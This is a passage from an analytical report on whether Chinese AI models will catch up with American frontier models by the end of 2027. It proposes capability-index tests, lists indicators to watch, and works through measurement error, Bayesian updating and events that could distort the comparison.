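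The most relevant published probability comes from FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gave a 13% chance, as of mid-2026, that an open-weight model will lead a major aggregate leaderboard "for at least 25% of days in calendar year 2027". FutureSearch put the chance of an open-weight model reaching first place at all at 35 to 45%, which implies that a model that got there would have roughly a one-in-three chance of leading for that many days.

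Staying there for a quarter of the year, or 91 days, is hard because the median lead lasts only about seven weeks. A day tied for the lead counts as half a day. The question also differs slightly from the one about China, because it includes American open-weight models and excludes closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. FutureSearch made its estimate when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was nine points from the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 soon cut that gap to three points. On the new version of the index, the gap is twice the original nine points, although the two versions are not directly comparable.

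Forecasting platforms offer limited evidence. In June 2025 Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, opened *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), a group of questions about the US lead on various benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Only 11 people made forecasts, too few to carry much weight, but the questions should produce a measurement of the lead when they resolve in June 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of forecasting past questions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which focused on whether AI would speed up its own development and how that would affect the leading companies. Its forecasts are therefore more about one possible cause of a widening gap between the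 United States and China than about the gap itself.

Lab executives, such as Anthropic's Chhabra, have mostly estimated the current gap between the United States and China. They are interested parties, and a forecaster can apply their estimates to 2027 only by assuming that the gap will stay the same.

The historical record gives another rough probability. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. If an event has not happened in T months, and nothing else is known about how likely it is, a standard rule puts the chance of its happening in the next t months at

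t / (T + t)

About 45 months have passed since GPT-4 came out, and 13 remain until the end of 2027. Dividing the 13 months left by the total of 58 gives a 22% chance that a Chinese model takes first place on the ECI by then. This estimate ignores how much closer Chinese models are than they were in 2023, which would raise it, and the threat to their supply of chips, which would lower it. Convergence is less likely than a brief first place, because it has to last. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4, which led for about a year, has stayed on top of the ECI for much more than three months, so one Chinese release would probably not be enough for convergence.

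## What to watch in 2027

People will still be arguing about the gap at the end of 2027 unless they agree beforehand which results would show that it has or hasn't closed. Two tests, one for convergence and one against it, could settle much of the dispute. No institution has adopted such a standard, so both tests are proposals, and their thresholds are partly a matter of judgement.

### A proposed test for convergence

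On this proposal, China has converged with the United States if it meets three conditions by 31 December 2027:

- The backward-looking gap on a broad index is at most two months.
- The gap stays at or below two months through two American flagship releases.
- Held-out tests in at least two fields, run by someone other than the developer, show a similarly short gap.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best candidate for the broad index. It covers many skills, and Epoch AI re-estimates old and new models together, so scores stay comparable when the benchmarks change. The Artificial Analysis index lacks this advantage. Its move to a new version in October 2026 immediately widened the measured US-China gap.

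A flagship release here means an American model that raises the best American ECI score by more than one point. Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 show nine such models, from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. They came out two months apart on average, at intervals of 16 to 113 days.

The second condition is harder to meet. Once an American developer releases a clearly better model, the gap grows daily, so Chinese developers have two months to match it and must then do the same for the next one. The whole test would take four to six months, so a Chinese model would have to come within two months of the frontier by about the end of August 2027.

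Three Chinese models have met the first condition in the past, if one applies Epoch AI's one-point rule to the September scores:

| Chinese model | Release | Lag on release | Time until the lag passed two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 7 days | 54 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 34 days | 27 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 58 days | 3 days |

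Each time, the lag passed two months before the next American flagship came out, because no Chinese developer had matched the American model already available. Qwen2.5-72B's lag was seven days only because of a near-tie, and would have been three months if the model had scored 0.1 points lower. In Epoch AI's older dataset, which ends in December 2025, the lag never fell below four months. A short lag on one day can therefore result from rounding or a revision of the scores, and the second condition guards against both.

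The third condition guards against models that do better on familiar tests than on new ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have narrowly met the first condition on its developer's own results, but not on CAISI's tests, which put it eight months behind.

### A matching test against convergence

The opposite test uses the same index with a higher threshold. The evidence refutes convergence if the gap on the index stays at four months or more from the second-to-last American flagship release of 2027 until the end of the year, and held-out tests also show a gap of at least four months.

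The gap between Chinese and American models is longest just before a Chinese developer catches up with the latest American model, and shortest just after a strong Chinese release. To prevent either side from picking a convenient date, the test for convergence uses the longest gap and the test against it uses the shortest.

If the gap were between two and four months at the end of 2027, it would be unclear whether China was catching up. The gap would be shorter than in 2026, but one more American release could widen it to that length again. A forecast of convergence by the end of 2027 would still have been wrong about the date.

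If the gap is not closing, it could be either steady or widening. A lasting lag of more than eight months would suggest that it is widening, because the lag behind the American trend line has been at most 8.3 months since September 2025. Ahmed raised the possibility of a nine-month lag, which would be just above that maximum.

### Why two months and four months

A threshold shorter than two months would be hard to measure. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, about 2.5 points either side of the middle. The American frontier gains 14 points a year, so 2.5 points is about two months of progress, and a two-week lag would be indistinguishable from no lag.

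Staggered release dates are another reason not to require a gap of zero. If two equally good developers each released a new model every two months, but in alternate months, each would be behind the other half the time.

The score of the American model is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to score more than one point above Kimi K3, has an interval of about the same width. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side, which gives standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

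√(1.5² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.2 points, or about 1.9 months

The next table uses this figure to show how often a measurement would fall on the right side of each threshold. The third column assumes that the convergence test requires three separate matches, an initial one and then one in response to each of the two American flagships.

| True lag | Measured at 2 months or less, once | The same, three times running | Measured at 4 months or more, once |
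|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 63% | 2% |
| 1 month | 70% | 35% | 5% |
| 2 months | 50% | 13% | 14% |
| 5 months | 5% | under 0.1% | 70% |
| 7 months | under 1% | under 0.1% | 95% |

A single match is fairly good evidence against a true lag of five months, and three in a row would almost rule it out. However, China would pass this test only about 63% of the time even if it had fully caught up. The test against convergence can also miss a real lag, because a true lag of five months would fall below the four-month line nearly a third of the time.

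These figures are rough. Many models' scores use the same benchmarks, so their errors are partly shared. This makes a single comparison more precise than the table implies, but it also makes three matches in a row less convincing than three independent ones. If the ECI favoured the skills that Chinese developers concentrate on, it would do so all three times. Held-out tests are the best protection against such a bias.

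Waiting for more results would also help. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the organisation updates the ECI periodically as new results arrive. The interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 6.2 points wide in the data to December 2025 and 2.9 points wide by September 2026, although a change in Epoch AI's statistical method may account for part of the narrowing. The fairest assessment of 2027 would use that year's release dates and the models' scores as of spring 2028.

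### Indicators for 2027

The tests will not be settled until late in the year, but the indicators in the next table could show earlier whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The last three columns are judgements about which reading would favour each view.

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Value in December 2026 | Closing | Steady | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on the ECI | Epoch AI, periodic | 5.9 months (1 September) | Under 4 months and falling | 4 to 8 months | Over 8 months and rising |
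| Lag in general government tests | CAISI, irregular | 6 months (GLM-5.2, July) | Under 4 months | 4 to 8 months | Over 8 months |
| Lag in hacking | AISI, irregular | 4 to 7 months (July), "broadly held" since | Under 4 months | 4 to 7 months | Over 7 months |
| Time to match GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) on the ECI | Epoch AI, periodic | No confirmed match | Before March 2027 | March to July 2027 | August 2027 or later |
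| Largest known Chinese training run | Epoch AI, irregular | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3% of the largest American estimate | Over 10% | 2% to 10% | Under 2% |
| Interval between Moonshot's major releases | The company's announcements | About six months | Kimi K4 by January, above the Chinese trend line | Kimi K4 by spring, near the line | Kimi K4 after June |
| Huawei's AI chip output | Epoch AI, irregular | 880,000 H100e in 2026, under 4% of Nvidia's | Over 10% of Nvidia's | 3% to 10% | About 1% |
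| Enforcement of the overseas computing rule | BIS, no regular figures | In force; existing data centres have until 17 February | Most Chinese customers keep their rented chips | Some lose them | Nearly all lose them |

The time to match a named model deserves more attention than it gets. An analyst chooses an American model on the day of its release, then waits for a Chinese model to come within one point of it. This measures the forward-looking gap directly, without a forecast, although the answer comes months later. The September scores give these results:

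| American model | Release | First Chinese model within one point | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
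| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None by 1 September | Over 5.9 |

The seven completed waits average six months and show no clear trend. Near-ties affect these waits less than they affect the daily lag. Kimi K2 Thinking came within one point of o3 with only 0.05 to spare, but if it had missed, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have reached that threshold 25 days later.

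Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. A Chinese model would score within a point of it by about 9 December if the wait is average, and by late January 2027 if the wait is as long as the longest in the table. Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max may already score that high. If no Chinese model does by the end of January, that would be early evidence that the gap is widening.

### Strong and weak indicators

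The strongest indicators measure capability directly, cover several fields and come from outside the AI companies. The ECI lag, the time to match a named model and CAISI's general evaluations all qualify. The first two use the same scores, so they should count as one piece of evidence when they agree. CAISI's evaluations are more independent and include private tests, but they have no fixed schedule. CAISI published general evaluations of Chinese models in November 2025, May 2026 and July 2026. If it tests no Chinese flagship in the second half of 2027, evidence for the third condition would have to come from other private tests.

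AISI's hacking tests are strong evidence about hacking, but AISI warns that they allow no inferences about other capabilities. It also says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. When a model stops partway through a long simulated attack, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of the plan. A model that improved at long tasks in general could therefore appear to have caught up in hacking skill.

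Some published figures come from existing data. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but took this figure from external data. Treating the figure and that data as separate evidence would be double-counting.

Training runs and chips can give earlier warning than test scores, but they are weaker evidence of capability. Qwen3-Max has the largest compute estimate of any Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher with less than a third of the compute. Epoch AI also labels the Qwen3-Max estimate "speculative". Larger Chinese runs may well have taken place since, so a higher figure in 2027 might reflect better information about 2026 runs. A Chinese run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP would still be informative, since that threshold is nearly seven times the Qwen3-Max estimate.

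Release intervals are ambiguous on their own. A late Kimi K4 could mean that Moonshot had lost its rented chips, or that it was training a much larger model. The score on release would help show which. If a model arrived six months late but scored six points higher than expected under the old schedule, China would have lost nothing except a period without a new flagship.

Enforcement of the computing rule is the hardest to observe, because neither BIS nor the data centres regularly publish who rents which chips. Rental prices and reports of missed launches are the best indirect evidence. The rule could affect chip access soon after the February deadline, but it would take longer to affect models, since the flagship models of early 2027 will mostly have used chips rented before the deadline. A strong Chinese release in March would not show that the rule had failed.

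### Rankings, usage, prices and share prices

Several popular indicators, including first place on Arena, are useful for other purposes but are weak evidence of who is at the frontier. Arena voters can prefer a model that fails at harder work. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 led in front-end coding but fell far behind on the hardest mathematics. First place in Arena's overall ranking would be broader, but it would still measure voters' preferences.

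Developers choose the tests, settings and rival models in their own benchmark tables. Moonshot's table for K3, for example, left out hacking and the hardest mathematics, where K3 was weak. A table like this can show that a model is worth testing, but not that the gap has closed.

Usage figures mostly reflect price and convenience. In July 2026, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, according to Axios. The two highest-scoring Chinese models on the ECI that month came from Moonshot and Alibaba, which were not in the top five, so usage was a poor guide even to which Chinese developers were ahead.

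OpenRouter's users also differ from AI customers in general. Many are developers who compare models and switch easily, while companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the figures. Because usage is counted in tokens, wordier models get a larger share for the same work. Most business tasks don't need the best model. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that the top American systems were still more capable, while Chinese labs were increasingly winning customers with lower prices.

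Prices are no better as a guide to capability. In AISI's tests, one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than either. By December some American models were cheaper than Chinese ones. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. The 15-point difference in scores is the evidence about capability, since the change in relative cost reflects efficiency and pricing.

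Price per token can be misleading even as a measure of cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) notes that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with a median of 63 million. K3's output tokens cost 70% less than Claude Fable 5's, but running all the tests on K3 cost only 57% less.

Taboga mainly studies how share prices responded to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. The table shows how much prices changed over the days of the main reaction to each model.

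| | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The two American indexes fell by almost the same amount each time, although R1 was 34 days behind the frontier on the ECI and K3 was over four months behind. Taboga argues that investors were responding to different news. R1 seemed to show that AI needed fewer chips than they had thought, which hurt Nvidia. K3 was priced much like its American rivals, and the heaviest losses were at other Chinese developers, which now had a stronger competitor. If investors had only been pricing in a narrower gap between the countries, they would have had less reason to sell shares in Z.ai, one of those Chinese developers.

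Even this reading is uncertain, because both periods fell in an earnings season and the July one also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate their effects. Investors also reacted to R1 four days after its release, so the timing of the reaction depended on when they noticed the model.

### How far one result should change a forecast

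Bayes' rule shows why a held-out match should count for more than a first place on Arena. Let C be convergence by the end of 2027 and E a new piece of evidence. Then

P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) / [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not C) × P(not C)]

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from data. Suppose someone starts with a 15% chance of convergence. They think a Chinese model would match the American leader on held-out tests with a probability of 60% if the countries are converging, and 10% if they aren't. After seeing such a match, they should raise their estimate to

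0.6 × 0.15 / (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85) = 0.090 / 0.175 ≈ 51%

Suppose they also think that a Chinese model would take first place on Arena with a probability of 90% if the countries are converging, but 50% even if they aren't. Seeing only that result should raise the estimate to

0.9 × 0.15 / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.135 / 0.560 ≈ 24%

The held-out match would be stronger evidence of convergence than the Arena result, because it is 6 times as likely if the countries are converging as if they aren't. For the Arena result, that ratio is only 1.8. The Arena result is more likely than the held-out match if the countries are converging, but it is also quite likely if they aren't.

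The same numbers also show what to conclude if nothing happens:

| Result by the end of 2027 | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Held-out match | 51% |
| No held-out match | 7% |
| First place on Arena | 24% |
| No first place on Arena | 3% |

On these assumptions, a year without a Chinese model in first place on Arena would be strong evidence against convergence, because a country that can't top Arena has probably not achieved the harder goal of matching US capability. A Chinese first place would be weak evidence for convergence.

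The starting estimate matters a lot. With a prior of 5%, the held-out match gives 24%, and with a prior of 30% it gives 72%. If both events happened, multiplying the two ratios would overstate the combined evidence, because a model that matched the leader on held-out tests would probably do well on Arena too.

### Events that would break the comparison

Some events would change the measured gap without a matching change in what developers can build. The most likely are American pauses and withheld models, since both happened in 2026. Longer American release delays can also make the lag between public releases shorter than the true lag. Analysts should therefore calculate the lag twice, once from release dates and once from the earliest date on which staff reportedly used each model, and conclude that China has converged only if it passes the test on both measures.

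The backward-looking gap must be dated from the first American model that matched the Chinese one, though. A commenter on a forum post titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models is under two months* replied that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and thought this put the true gap at about six months. But the post was about Kimi K2.6, which was much weaker than Mythos. Mythos's existence shows that the American lead in points was larger than the public scores implied, but not when American developers first reached K2.6's level.

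Chinese developers might also stop publishing weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones would then no longer be a way to compare China with the United States, and analysts should compare developers by country instead. Testing would also become harder. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which left an unusually wide margin of error. Analysts should not judge whether a closed Chinese model meets the third condition until outside testers have had full access through an API. If Chinese developers began to keep their best models private, the lag measured from public models would overstate the true lag, and the correction for release delays would have to be made in the opposite direction.

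Stolen weights would be harder to handle. A Chinese developer that obtained the best American model would have frontier capability at once, but would not be able to build the next model alone. Analysts should count the copy in full when assessing military use or hacking. When assessing whether China has caught up in developing AI, they should exclude the stolen model and anything trained from it, and continue the series with other developers' models. However, they may not know about the theft. A Chinese model far above the trend line with no sign of a large training run would be suspicious, but a better training method could produce the same result.

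An agreement between the two governments to slow or stop AI development would distort the measured lag. Suppose both countries stopped for six months when China was five months behind. Under Epoch AI's rule, the gap would keep growing by a day each day and reach eleven months, although neither country's models had changed. Analysts should exclude the pause from the lag, or measure the gap in points until releases resume. If the agreement instead set a maximum capability for both countries, Chinese models could catch up while American developers were held at the limit. The gap would then actually close, but only for as long as the agreement held, so the test for convergence should start again when it ended.
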